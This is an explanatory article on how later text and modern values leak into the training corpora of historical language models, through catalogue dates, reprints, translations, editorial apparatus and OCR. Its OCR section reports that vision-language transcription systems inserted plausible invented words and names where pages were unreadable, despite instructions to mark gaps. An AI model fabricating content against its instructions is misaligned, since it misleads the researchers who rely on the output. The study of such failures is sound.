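# Temporal leakage of modern values into historical training corpora

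## What is temporal leakage, and why does it matter for a model's values?

Temporal leakage occurs when text written after a chosen date gets into the training data of a language model that was meant to exclude it. For example, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried to train the model talkie-1930 only on English text from before 1931. When a user asked it who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three pieces of his New Deal legislation. They publish the exchange in *Introducing talkie* and attribute the leak to imperfect filtering of the training text.

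The answer is also partly wrong. It ends Roosevelt's presidency in 1937, though he served until 1945, and it dates two 1933 laws to 1935. Leaked knowledge tends to be fragmentary and muddled in this way. Levine and colleagues report that talkie also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes an exchange in which the same model, when asked directly, doubts that a second world war will come, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." Some prompts draw out leaked knowledge and others don't, so one answer that shows none is weak evidence that a model is free of it.

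Text from the 1930s or later can enter a collection of old books through reissues. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book reissued in 1960 with a new preface. If the library's record still carries the first date, the preface goes into the training data with the rest of the book. Such prefaces are part of the editorial apparatus, which also includes the footnotes, glossaries, notices and catalogue data that others later add to an old text. Cleaning removes some of this material, and the later text known or estimated to remain is called the residue.

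### How a historical language model works

A historical language model is trained, or meant to be trained, only on text from before a chosen date, called the cutoff. Otherwise it learns like any other language model, by predicting what comes next in a text.

A tokenizer first cuts the training text into tokens, which are mostly words and parts of words. The model reads a stretch of text and gives every token it knows a probability of being the next one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that make it up) to make that token a little more probable in that context. This is repeated through the whole corpus, often several times. Nobody marks any sentence as true or admirable, so the trained model continues a text roughly as its sources would have, prejudices included. Kocur (2026), in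 *Wieszcz-XIX*, therefore warns that a set of Polish models reproduce the antisemitic statements of their period.

The same probabilities yield a measure of how much a text surprises a model. A token that the model thought had a one-in-two chance costs one bit, and a token with a chance of 1 in 1,024 costs ten. Add up the bits for a passage, divide by the passage's length in bytes, and the result is its bits per byte:

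$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p_i}{\text{length of the passage in bytes}}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token. Dividing by bytes and not by tokens matters because two tokenizers cut the same passage into different numbers of pieces. Levine and colleagues computed this figure for nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from a *New York Times* history feature. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. So the cutoff leaves a visible mark on the model, Roosevelt notwithstanding.

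A model that has had only this training is a base model. It only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Instruction tuning trains it to answer requests, using either example answers or a judge's preferences between answers. This step is awkward for a historical model because the examples usually come from people alive today or from present-day models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) objects that either source would introduce the modern information and perspectives that the cutoff was meant to exclude. The chat version of talkie was tuned with a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

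Developers choose their cutoffs for different reasons. Luo and colleagues stop at 1913 because the First World War began the year after. The reason for talkie was copyright, since works from before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) uses the First Opium War, the conventional start of modern history in Chinese historiography. The table lists the main models and, where a project has released several sizes, gives the range or the largest.

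| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 983 million | 12,262 books in Classical Chinese, 1.28 billion characters |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | up to 1.2 billion | London English, 1800–1875 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million | Victorian British texts, 1837–1899 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | English from before 1900 |
| Ranke-4B (a family) | from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens of historical text |
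| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library |
| Wieszcz-XIX (three models) | 1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million | About 3.1 billion words of Polish, 1800–1918, mostly periodicals |
| talkie-1930 | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law |

The cutoff column gives the cutoffs the makers intended, which can differ from the actual dates of the training texts. Liu is unusually frank about this and describes Lüshi-1840 as selected and cleaned for an 1840 cutoff, with known exceptions, which is a weaker claim than saying that the training data contains no later text.

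The Chinese and Polish models, both from autumn 2026, are the newest in the table and extend the field beyond English. The entry price has also fallen. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 that cost about $80. Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger talkie, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. No sign of that release has been found, and social scientists publishing in September were still using the 13-billion-parameter version.

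### Why researchers build them

Historians and social scientists want a source without hindsight. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who made the Ranke-4B models at the University of Zurich, compare an ordinary language model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938. The historian cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed, and no prompt can remove that hindsight from the model. A model trained on no text about the war avoids this problem. In 2024 the psychologist Michael Varnum and three co-authors suggested in the journal *PNAS* that such models might serve as simulated participants and approximate the psychological responses of populations that researchers can no longer study directly.

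In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied how talkie affects living people. They asked 240 participants to predict how a model would judge contested practices, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. About half predicted talkie's judgments, and the rest predicted GPT-5.5's. Before and after the task, participants rated how much people of a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. On a seven-point scale, the rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

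That result depends on where talkie's verdicts come from. If some of them came from text written in the 1960s, participants would have revised their picture of 1930 based on evidence from the wrong decade. Yakura and colleagues recognize this risk and require that the temporal boundary hold for the system people actually use, including any tuning. Tuning is easy to lose track of. According to one appendix of their paper, the talkie they deployed was instruction-tuned, but according to another, the historical model has no instruction tuning.

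Other researchers care about discovery. Levine and colleagues ask, as Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis did, whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. They would like to try the same with inventions from after talkie's cutoff, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935. Results so far are modest. After seeing a few sample programs, models trained on pre-1931 text can write some correct Python, a programming language invented about sixty years after their cutoff. But the correct programs are all one-liners or small changes to a sample. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a cipher and wrote the decoding function by changing an addition to a subtraction.

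A moral version of Hassabis's question is whether a model can conclude, for example, that the subordination of women is wrong when most of its sources take it for granted. A dissenting answer is one that goes against what most of the training text says on a matter. If a model reached one from its period sources alone, that would suggest that a language model can criticise the outlook it learned from. People who talk to these models seem drawn to this issue without prompting. Participants who used talkie asked it whether women were equal to men and whether all races were equal, and often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by another standard.

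This last use needs the cleanest corpus. A study of average attitudes can probably tolerate a little later text, since a few stray passages should not move an average far. But a dissenting answer is interesting because the sources give it so little support, and a few stray passages could supply that support. One physics textbook from the 1920s might also spoil Hassabis's test, but an auditor can search for general relativity's names, notation and publication date, and can be confident that no text of 1911 contains the finished theory. The claim that women are men's equals has no such markers, and many people had published it before the earliest cutoff in the table.

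### Leaked facts and leaked judgements

Factual leakage is temporal leakage that shows up as knowledge of later events, people or things. It can be identified by checking dates. Liu's first attempt at an 1840 model failed in this way. The prompt listed the reign names of the Qing emperors in order, up to the one current in 1840, and the model's most probable next character was the first character of the following reign name, which came into use in 1851. No writer in 1840 could have known that name, so the training data must have included later text.

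Value leakage shows as later moral or political judgements, and it need not bring any later fact with it. Here the calendar is no help. Interracial marriage was one of the twelve topics that Yakura and colleagues put to talkie, and the answer they used from it called such marriages "unsuccessful", on the ground that differences of race are hostile to harmony. Imagine that it had defended them. Massachusetts repealed its ban on interracial marriage in 1843, after abolitionists had campaigned against it, so a defence could go back to a Boston newspaper of those years. It could also go back to the introduction that an editor of the 1960s wrote for a volume of abolitionist letters. The two passages might agree almost word for word, and the model's answer carries no label to say which of them it came from. The Boston newspaper would be period dissent, meaning writing from before the cutoff that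 already opposed the prevailing values of its time. (Dissenting answers have further possible explanations, tuning among them.)

Yakura and colleagues tried to check talkie's morals against the public opinion of its own day, but every available poll was conducted after the model's cutoff. Gallup's questions begin in 1935, and those of the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, begin in 1972. Talkie's answers matched public opinion on five of the eight topics taken from Gallup. The comparison cannot show whether the three mismatches come from leakage, from a change of opinion between 1930 and the poll, or from a gap that had always existed between what people thought and what was printed.

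Texts that report facts often express judgements too, so factual tests can indirectly give good reason to worry about leaked values. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, could produce an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the answer to a source volume that their date filter had missed. That volume very likely also takes some view of segregation, which the model would have been trained on as well.

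A model that shows no knowledge of later events may still have been trained on later text. After training the Polish models, Kocur checked the catalogue records of one source and found 79 translations in the corpus that were still under copyright. A recent translation of an old novel can bring in a later writer's words for race, sex or class without mentioning any later event. The amounts are small, with text that is certainly later making up 0.04% of the corpus and an upper bound of 0.38% for that source. Tests on a model can also miss small amounts of later text. Liu searched the cleaned corpus of Lüshi-1840 and found prefaces, editors' notes and at least four whole books from after 1840, none of which showed up in the tests run on the finished model.

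Those tests, like most published ones, check for knowledge of events. Luo and colleagues built a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, with questions about what happened and when, but none about whether it was right. They acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into their model without showing up in the results, and that such values are hard to detect because someone has to elicit particular answers and then judge them.

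## Why is a catalogue date not enough to keep later text out?

Tests on a finished model can miss leaks, so developers rely mainly on keeping later text out of the corpus. A collection may hold a million volumes, too many to read, so developers usually compare the year in each library record with the cutoff and drop every later volume. This works only if a volume contains no text written after the year in its record, and some volumes contain text written more than a century after it.

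### The dates a text can have

*Estimating the Date of First Publication in a Large-Scale Digital Library* (Bamman, Carney and colleagues, 2017) uses Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* to show how many dates one text can have. Austen wrote the novel in about 1797, according to the notes published with the paper's data, and it first appeared in 1813. The digital library HathiTrust holds a 1920 copy, which reprints a 1906 edition and was scanned in the 21st century.

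Which date is right depends on the question. Someone tracing the first use of a word wants 1813, and someone studying typefaces wants 1906 or 1920. A historical language model needs the year in which the particular volume went to press, because nothing printed on a page can be younger than its printing. (Libraries and scanning software add text later still, which the next section takes up.)

| Kind of date | Example | Effect of filtering on it |
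|---|---|---|
| Composition | *Pride and Prejudice*, about 1797 | Lets in every later edition, with whatever its editors added |
| First publication | *Pride and Prejudice*, 1813 | Lets in later editions, and treats an old manuscript as new when it finally reaches print |
| This edition or printing | *Pride and Prejudice*, 1906 or 1920 | Keeps out later additions, but drops old text that survives only in late reprints |
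| This translation | An English *Attic Nights*, 1795, from a Latin work of the second century | Keeps out a later translator's wording, which the date of the original would let in |
| Start of a series | Journal of the US House of Representatives, 1789 | Lets in every later volume of the series |
| Scan or web release | A novel of 1904, released online in 2004 | Drops nearly everything |

### What the catalogue field records

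Libraries exchange catalogue records in a format called MARC 21. Each record can hold two dates, Date 1 and Date 2, and a date-type code that defines what they mean. For a single book, Date 1 is normally the year of printing. For a journal or other serial, the dates usually describe the whole run.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in the Harvard collection that supplies nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text. Its chart of the collection by year leaves out serials because their date fields tended to give "the publication's lifespan" rather than the year of the volume. It also leaves out blank dates, dates with unknown digits (such as "18uu" for some year in the 1800s) and records whose cataloguer had not tried to code a date. These exclusions left 729,604 of 1,075,899 volumes with a usable year and 32.19% without one.

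The published data set contains all three pieces of information, each in its own column. But a program that reads only the first column gets a four-digit number that could be either the year of printing or the year a series began. A mistaken filter could let through a lot of later text. The counts by decade add up to 24,344 volumes from 1930 or later, excluding serials.

### How a volume from after 1968 passed a 1913 filter

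Luo and colleagues filtered the Harvard books by each record's primary date. They later found that this filter had let in later volumes of serials that started before 1913, and they traced two of TypewriterLM's wrong-era answers to such volumes.

One volume belongs to *Mineral resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. A library describes a series like this in one record, and each scanned volume gets that record's date. The filter therefore compared 1882 with the 1913 cutoff and kept the volume. But a passage in the volume describes the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia as "declared October 18, 1918", so the volume must have gone to press after that day. When someone asked the trained model what year the republic was founded, it answered that Czechoslovakia had been proclaimed a republic on November 27, 1918.

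The other volume comes from the Journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. A passage in it credits Martin Luther King and those who joined him with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and a fair housing law. If that last law is the Fair Housing Act of 1968, the volume was published at least 179 years after its catalogue date of 1789. When an earlier version of TypewriterLM was prompted about an event described as "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA", its output gave the year as 1964 and included the claim that the act had removed barriers to social services and schools. The current version does not reproduce this answer exactly.

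Luo and colleagues rightly call these volumes "potential sources". The match shows that the corpus contained a passage from which the model could have learned the fact, but not that the model learned it there. In the Czechoslovak case, the day in the answer differs from the day in the passage, and neither is the usual date, October 28. The model may have garbled what it read, or it may have read about the republic somewhere else as well. A firmer test would be to remove the volume, retrain the model and repeat the question, but that takes a lot of compute with seven billion parameters. Luo and colleagues have also not yet found a source for a third leak, an answer that places the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, so serial dates may not explain every leak.

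The House Journal matters much more for values than the minerals yearbook does. The passage about King presents the civil rights laws as the achievement of a movement. The model's answer is also approving and describes the act as having "expanded freedom of choice", a phrase that does not occur in the passage as Luo and colleagues quote it. The same volume could have shaped the model's answers on segregation even where they contained no year that would reveal the leak.

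Later volumes can also discuss earlier events. The 1920s volumes of a historical journal founded in 1880 would pass the filter, and an article in them on slavery or the conquest of India might mention nothing that happened after 1913. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff could come from a later account of it, but their test counts such an answer as a success.

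A copyright check does not keep these volumes out either. In the United States, books and journals from the years just after 1913 are old enough to be in the public domain, and federal government publications, such as the two traced here, have no copyright regardless of age.

Bamman and colleagues noted in 2017, before anyone had trained these models, that records for a series often give the year of its first volume as Date 1. For series, they instead took the year from a separate field in HathiTrust's records. The library's data may therefore contain a better date even when Date 1 is useless, but a developer has to know to look for it.

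### Reprints

Bamman and colleagues also measured how far library dates in general differ from dates of first publication. They drew three samples of about 1,100 books each from HathiTrust's public-domain holdings: one random, one of fiction, and one with roughly equal numbers from each decade between 1750 and 1922. For each book they searched catalogues, bibliographies and the prefaces of other editions for evidence of an earlier printing. They managed to date 2,706 books.

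In the random sample, 7.1% of books had a catalogue date at least ten years away from first publication. The figure was 10.3% for fiction and 10.8% for the sample spread across decades. Under 1% of books in each sample had a gap of a century or more. The researchers left out compilations, which made up about a fifth of the books, so these figures probably understate how many volumes have no single good date. A volume of collected essays or letters can contain text from many different years.

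A catalogue date that is ten years late is an error in a study of changing language, but by itself it does no harm to a historical model. If the record dates an 1813 novel to 1906, both the novel and anything an editor added in 1906 still fall before a 1913 cutoff.

Correcting a catalogue date to the year a work first appeared can let later text into a corpus. The best simple method that Bamman and colleagues found was to group records whose titles and authors match in their first 25 characters, then assign every book in a group its earliest year. This method and a variant that also compares the texts cut the average error by 25 to 30%. But the method would also date a 1960 edition of *Pride and Prejudice* with a new introduction to 1813. Bamman and colleagues knowingly chose to date the core work and ignore supplementary text. That suits their purpose, but it is wrong for a model with a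 cutoff, because the new introduction would pass as text from 1813. *MajinBook* (2025) likewise links the available editions of more than half a million books to the original work and its first publication date. Anyone using those dates to build a historical corpus would also need the date of each edition.

An old text can enter a corpus through a modern edition. TypewriterLM's corpus, for example, includes five pamphlets from the American Revolution, taken from a collection that Bernard Bailyn edited in 1965. They make up a tiny part of the corpus, about 80,000 tokens. The pamphlets are from the right century, but whether they are safe to include depends on how much other text from the 1965 volume was copied with them.

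Catalogue dates can also make old text look new. Momen, Schaaf and Mehler (2025) explain in *Filling the Temporal Void* that Project Gutenberg, a free library of more than 75,000 e-books, records the date it released each e-book, and that other websites often copy this date as the year of publication. *The Crossing*, a 1904 novel by the American writer Winston Churchill, is therefore dated 2004. Filtering by these dates would leave a historical corpus empty, so the year of publication has to come from another source.

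Momen and colleagues first tried to date 15 books by hand. They found the earliest known year in the Library of Congress catalogue for only five of the books, in the union catalogue WorldCat for seven, and in the books' own pages for 12. They then had a present-day language model estimate the year from the first and last 5,000 tokens of each book. On 7,168 books with a known date, the model found the exact year 84% of the time, and half of its wrong answers were within about six years of the correct one. An error of that size matters only for books close to the cutoff.

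However, Momen and colleagues also looked for the earliest year, taking the oldest when the model's reply contained several. A developer who wants to exclude later text should ask for the newest year. The opening pages are a sensible place to look, since a reissue often has its own date there. Bamman and colleagues also tried dating books by their vocabulary, but their setup can't be used to exclude later text because they skipped the first tenth and last 6% of every book, where prefaces, notes and advertisements usually are.

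### Translations

A new translation is new text, however old the original is. Bamman and colleagues therefore date William Beloe's English version of the *Attic Nights* to 1795, when it came out, though Aulus Gellius, who wrote the Latin original, died around the year 180. A database that dated Beloe's version by the Latin original would be wrong by about sixteen centuries.

A translator's wording can also carry later values, which is the risk with the copyrighted translations Kocur found in the Polish corpus. In her 2017 *Odyssey*, Emily Wilson calls the women who serve in Odysseus's household "slaves", where many earlier English versions call them "maids" or "servants". Her word is arguably closer to the Greek, but it also changes how the reader sees the household, and a model trained on it would learn to describe that ancient household in 2017 terms.

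### Texts that waited for a publisher

Some texts were written before a cutoff but printed only after it. It is hard to decide, for example, whether Jeremy Bentham's essay on sex between men belongs in the training data of a model with a cutoff of 1840. Scholars usually date the manuscript to about 1785, when the act was a capital crime in England. Bentham argued that the law had no good reason to punish it, but he never published the essay. Louis Crompton's edition appeared in 1978.

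Bentham's essay belongs in the corpus if the purpose is to learn what a person of his time could think. He reached his conclusion with the knowledge and arguments available to him, so the essay is an example of period dissent. But if the model is supposed to represent the reading public of 1840, the essay should be left out, because that public never saw it and was not influenced by its argument.

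Even if Crompton's transcription is perfect, someone in the 1970s still had to decide that the manuscript was worth publishing, and the *Journal of Homosexuality*, which printed it, was only a few years old. Manuscripts that defend views nobody now holds probably take longer to get published. A corpus that includes old texts from late editions therefore partly reflects a later period's judgement about which old texts deserve attention. Modern values can affect the training data in this way even if it contains no modern sentences, so deleting introductions and footnotes won't fix the problem.

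Diaries, private letters and speeches are also often published long after they were written. Corpus builders could record both the date of writing and the date of publication, and keep such texts in a separate group that a training run can include or leave out. If a model condemned the punishment of same-sex acts only when Bentham's essay was in its training data, the essay would be the likely source of that answer. The values would date from the eighteenth century, but the answer would be poor evidence that a model can reach them from sources that took the opposite view.

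### Ranke-4B's rule and its price

Göttlich and colleagues use a stricter rule for the Ranke-4B models. Göttlich explained in an online discussion in December 2025 that the team drops a document if its source lists the date as uncertain, and uses the latest date if several are possible. During training, the team also checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and not from after it.

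Under this rule, the 1925 book reissued in 1960 counts as a 1960 book, but only if its record has both years. The rule would probably have caught TypewriterLM's two serials, since a serial's record often has an end date or a mark that the series is still running. But it would have removed each series entirely, including more than 120 years of the House Journal from before 1913.

Dating books by edition can also exclude old works. Nearly all of the Austen volumes in HathiTrust's public-domain collection date from after her death in 1817, and most of them from almost a century after it. The earliest copy of *Persuasion* that Bamman and colleagues found there is from 1863. If a model with an 1840 cutoff were trained on this collection, with every book dated by its edition, its training data would omit *Persuasion*, though Austen's contemporaries could read it. *A two-sided academic landscape*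 (2016) reports a similar distortion in Google Scholar, which merges the editions of a book and usually shows the year of the latest. Among the 600 most cited books, this made many more appear to date from the most recent decade than actually did.

Dropping documents with doubtful dates also shrinks the corpus. Bamman and colleagues cite an estimate that 13% of HathiTrust's books have no publication date in their records, and *What Library Digitization Leaves Out* (2020) describes missing or unreliable dates as relatively common for nineteenth-century titles. Developers could keep some of these books, because they only need to know which side of the cutoff a book falls on. A book dated "18uu" has no exact year, but every year it could stand for is before a 1913 cutoff.

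Göttlich gave no figure for how much text the rule removes, but the kind of text may matter more than the amount. Cheap pamphlets and tracts seem more likely than bound books to lack a printed date, and reformers published a great deal in that form. Other dissenting works had small first printings and became easy to find only when later readers reprinted them. A strict rule excludes the prefaces those readers added, but it may also exclude the works themselves. So if a model trained on strictly filtered text never produces criticism of the subordination of women, one possible reason is that the filter removed the texts that criticized it.

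## What do later editors, libraries and scanning software add, change or leave out?

A book published in 1868 and correctly dated in its catalogue record can still bring later text into a corpus. The library stamps the title page, the scanning company adds a notice to the page images, and software introduces errors when it converts those images to text. A later edition of the same work may also include an editor's introduction and footnotes. Editors and software also change the original words, and libraries decide which books get scanned.

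### Additions

Some additions can carry much more moral judgement than others. The table ranks the common ones from least to most and compares them with the cleaning rules Luo and colleagues list for TypewriterLM.

| Addition | Moral judgement it can carry | Named in TypewriterLM's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Library stamps, mottoes, catalogue numbers, donor notes | Practically none | Yes, removed |
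| Web addresses and stray web-page code | None | Yes, removed |
| Rights notices and scanning notices such as "Digitized by Google" | None | No |
| Subject headings from a catalogue | A little, through the choice of a present-day term for a people or a practice | No |
| Glossaries | Some, for example a remark that a word is now offensive | No |
| Content warnings | A verdict, usually without reasons | No |
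| Footnotes | A verdict, often with a reason, on the same page as the passage | No |
| Introductions | A verdict with a full argument, often quoting the passage | No |

The rules therefore cover the additions that matter least for values. None of the listed rules would remove the introduction to a modern edition that got past the date filter. This does not prove that the corpus contains modern introductions, since most of its volumes are old printings and the filter should have kept modern editions out, apart from the gaps already described.

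Excluding all introductions would not help much. An introduction written in 1890 for a book from 1790 is a good source for a model with a cutoff of 1913, and it may contain some of the best evidence of what people in 1890 thought of their grandparents' morals. The developer needs to know when an introduction was written, which is harder to establish than whether a book has one.

Some of the rules also remove useful old text. Luo and colleagues cut title-page imprint lines, which give details such as the price and the publisher's address. An imprint usually also includes the year of printing, so a developer who deletes it without saving a copy may lose the best evidence of the text's edition. Luo and colleagues also discard paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters from the Harvard books, which must accidentally remove many short footnotes and many short lines of period dialogue.

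The most noticeable leaks probably affect a model's values the least. Luo and colleagues mention that TimeCapsuleLLM, the model of London English from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". That notice appears many times in each of thousands of scanned books, so training repeats it often. An editor's introduction may occur only once in the corpus, so the model is unlikely to recite it, and users would have no particular phrase to recognise. In the Polish corpus, Kocur found that 3,021 documents still contained "http" after cleaning, mostly from watermarks that digital libraries had put on genuine period pages. These watermarks are easy to find in a search but express no moral views.

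Modern editors tend to comment where an author's morals differ most from their own. A historian who reissues a defence of slavery will probably explain in the introduction what was wrong with it, and may quote its worst passages to rebut them. This commentary is therefore most common on the topics that researchers later ask a historical model about, such as race, empire and the position of women.

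The position of a footnote also matters. TypewriterLM can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, enough for many pages, so when a footnote comes after the passage it criticises, the model can learn to follow the old claim with the modern objection. If a user later gives the model a similar claim, it may respond with a similar objection. This follows from how training works, but the effect has not been measured, and its size would depend on how often such pairs occur.

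### Changes to the wording

Many of the changes editors have made to old books are themselves old. Thomas Bowdler's *Family Shakespeare*, published in full in 1818, left out or softened whatever he thought unfit to read aloud in a family. It changed Lady Macbeth's "damned spot" to "crimson spot". Such changes make the text unreliable for studying Shakespeare, but it is a legitimate source for a model with a cutoff of 1913, and a good one on the manners of 1818.

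Later revisions are the problem, especially when the book keeps its old title and author. In Hugh Lofting's *The Story of Doctor Dolittle* (1920), an African prince wants to be white, and the doctor bleaches his face. A 1988 American edition rewrote the episode to remove this wish and dropped racial terms elsewhere. In NewSouth Books' 2011 edition of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a novel from the 1880s, the editor Alan Gribben replaced a racial slur that occurs more than 200 times with "slave".

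Revisions like these change what a model learns about the period without stating a judgment that the model could repeat. In the revised *Dolittle*, a popular children's author of 1920 no longer treats a Black character's wish to be white as a joke. A model trained on many such texts would seem less prejudiced than the originals, and a search for added passages wouldn't reveal why. TypewriterLM's rules only detect added lines, so they miss replaced words, which can be found only by comparing the text with an early copy. It is unknown how many revised editions the existing corpora contain. The number may be small, since publishers hold copyright in recent revisions and free digital libraries usually work from early printings.

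Dataset developers sometimes make changes of their own. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) introduced PG-19, a widely used collection of Project Gutenberg books from before 1919. According to the paper, the developers removed the licence text, then replaced discriminatory words with placeholder codes, using a word list from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator.

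This masking adds no modern sentences, and the rest of a masked sentence still expresses the author's contempt. But the choice of words to mask follows present-day British broadcasting standards, even for a book from 1850. A word that was neutral in 1850 and later became a slur would disappear, while an insult that has since gone out of use would stay. A model trained on PG-19 cannot learn to use the masked words, so the absence of slurs from its answers would not show how polite its sources were. Anyone who measured prejudice by counting slurs would get a figure far too low.

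Modernised spelling is much less serious. The Polish library Wolne Lektury prints old literary works in current spelling. Kocur's corpus includes them despite this because the text is clean, and they make up less than 1% of it. Changing a noun's ending from *-cya* to *-cja* doesn't bring modern views of women into a text. It does remove a clue to the text's age, but in Polish that clue was never very reliable, because both spellings were in print long before 1918.

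### Errors of transcription

Most historical corpora begin as photographs of pages, which software must turn into text. This is called optical character recognition, or OCR. Its usual measure of quality is the character error rate, which compares the output with a correct transcription:

$$\text{character error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of character substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn one text into the other, and $N$ is the length of the correct transcription.

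Ordinary OCR software works mainly from the shapes on the page, and it typically errs by garbling text, reading "tbe" for "the" or running two columns together. Kocur drew twenty passages of about 400 characters from the Polish corpus and tried to correct them by hand. In eleven of them, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine were beyond repair because the software had interleaved columns, brought in fragments of neighbouring articles or broken off in the middle of a word. A model learns less from such text, but it doesn't learn later values from it, since two mixed-up columns from 1880 still consist of words from 1880.

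Newer systems use vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. They generate a transcription token by token, using both the image and patterns learned from their training text, most of which is recent. The makers of talkie found that such systems inserted modern facts into the old texts they transcribed. Transcription can therefore leak later text into a corpus even if every page is old and carries no editor's note.

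Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, examined this behaviour on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The best of the new systems had a median character error rate, the standard measure, of 1.72%, against 11.86% for Tesseract, a widely used conventional program. But some of the new systems added names to lists of people, and some replaced one person or country with another, usually where the page was legible. Where part of a page was unreadable, most of them wrote plausible words, although their instructions told them to mark unreadable passages and not to invent missing text. Different systems put different words in the same place, which suggests that the words came from the systems' training and not from the page.

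*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems trained on the same kind of material, using about 10,000 lines from English books printed from the eighteenth century onward. The vision-language model got 0.60% of characters wrong, compared with 1.05% for the specialised OCR model. But the vision-language model also modernised some spellings, such as "Antient" to "Ancient", and sometimes wrote a different word that fitted the sentence, as when "rigorously enforced" became "merely enforced".

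A change like that barely raises the character error rate. Turning "rigorously" into "merely" takes seven edits, which add 0.35 percentage points on a page of 2,000 characters. Seven misprints of "tbe" for "the" add the same amount without changing the meaning. A spelling checker won't catch the error either, since "merely" is a correctly spelled word. A reader of the finished text would think that a rule had been laxly applied.

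Transcription errors can make a text look older as well as more modern. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested twelve models on 1,029 pages of Russian books from the second half of the eighteenth century. Several models inserted letters that Peter the Great's reforms had already removed from this kind of print, although Levchenko had expected them to modernise the text. GPT-4o inserted such letters in 59% of the files. The models seem to have applied general features of old Russian without regard to the decade.

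Developers can also have a language model correct ordinary OCR output, usually without showing the model the page. This can work well. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports character error rates as low as 1.53% on historical newspapers after correction, though smaller models tended to add text instead of repairing it. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four teams corrected English, French and German texts from the seventeenth to the twentieth century. Correction often improved the text, but the systems had a recurring fault of changing passages that were already nearly clean. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) reports worse scores after correction in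 every setup tested. In one case the language model replaced the correct Latin word "possessores" with the Spanish "poseedores".

Ehrmann and colleagues scored the results with search in mind, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Someone searching a newspaper archive can accept a few invented words in exchange for a corrected text. The developer of a historical model has more reason to leave garbled words uncorrected, because they reduce what the model can learn but add nothing from after the cutoff.

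How far all this affects values is still an open question. Gardella and Vesalainen and their colleagues present the altered meanings as examples, so they give no rate at which transcription changes a moral judgement, and the published examples don't lean in any one moral direction. There is still some reason to expect errors to lean towards modern values. When the page is unclear, a vision-language model relies on patterns in its training data, and a model trained on recent text is less likely to produce a statement that nobody would print today. If a faint line in a book of 1850 calls a people "degraded", the model might well transcribe it as something milder. To check this, someone could transcribe the same faint pages by hand and by machine and compare only the words of praise and blame.

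### What nobody kept or scanned

A text reaches a corpus only if somebody kept a copy, somebody scanned it and software could read the scan. Each step leaves some texts out. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with OCR quality scores above 92 and British Library pages with scores above 80. Cheap paper and worn type are harder to read, so these cutoffs probably remove more penny pamphlets than leather-bound histories.

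Kocur documents in unusual detail who digitised the Polish corpus. The digital library of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków supplied 78.6% of the text, so whatever that library did not collect is scarce in the corpus too. Poland did not exist as a state for most of the period. Of the documents from the Internet Archive, which supplied nearly all of the corpus, 62% were published in the part of Poland ruled by Austria-Hungary and only 23% under Russian rule, where censors were generally stricter. The models were therefore trained on much more of what Poles could print in Kraków and Lwów than of what they could print in Warsaw.

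Some of these gaps have mundane causes. The Polish National Library holds the best collection of newspapers and magazines from the period, but in the summer of 2026 its server required a login to access the text, so the corpus contains none of it. The text has since become freely available. The login requirement had nothing to do with anyone's values, but it may have affected the models' output as much as many editorial decisions did.

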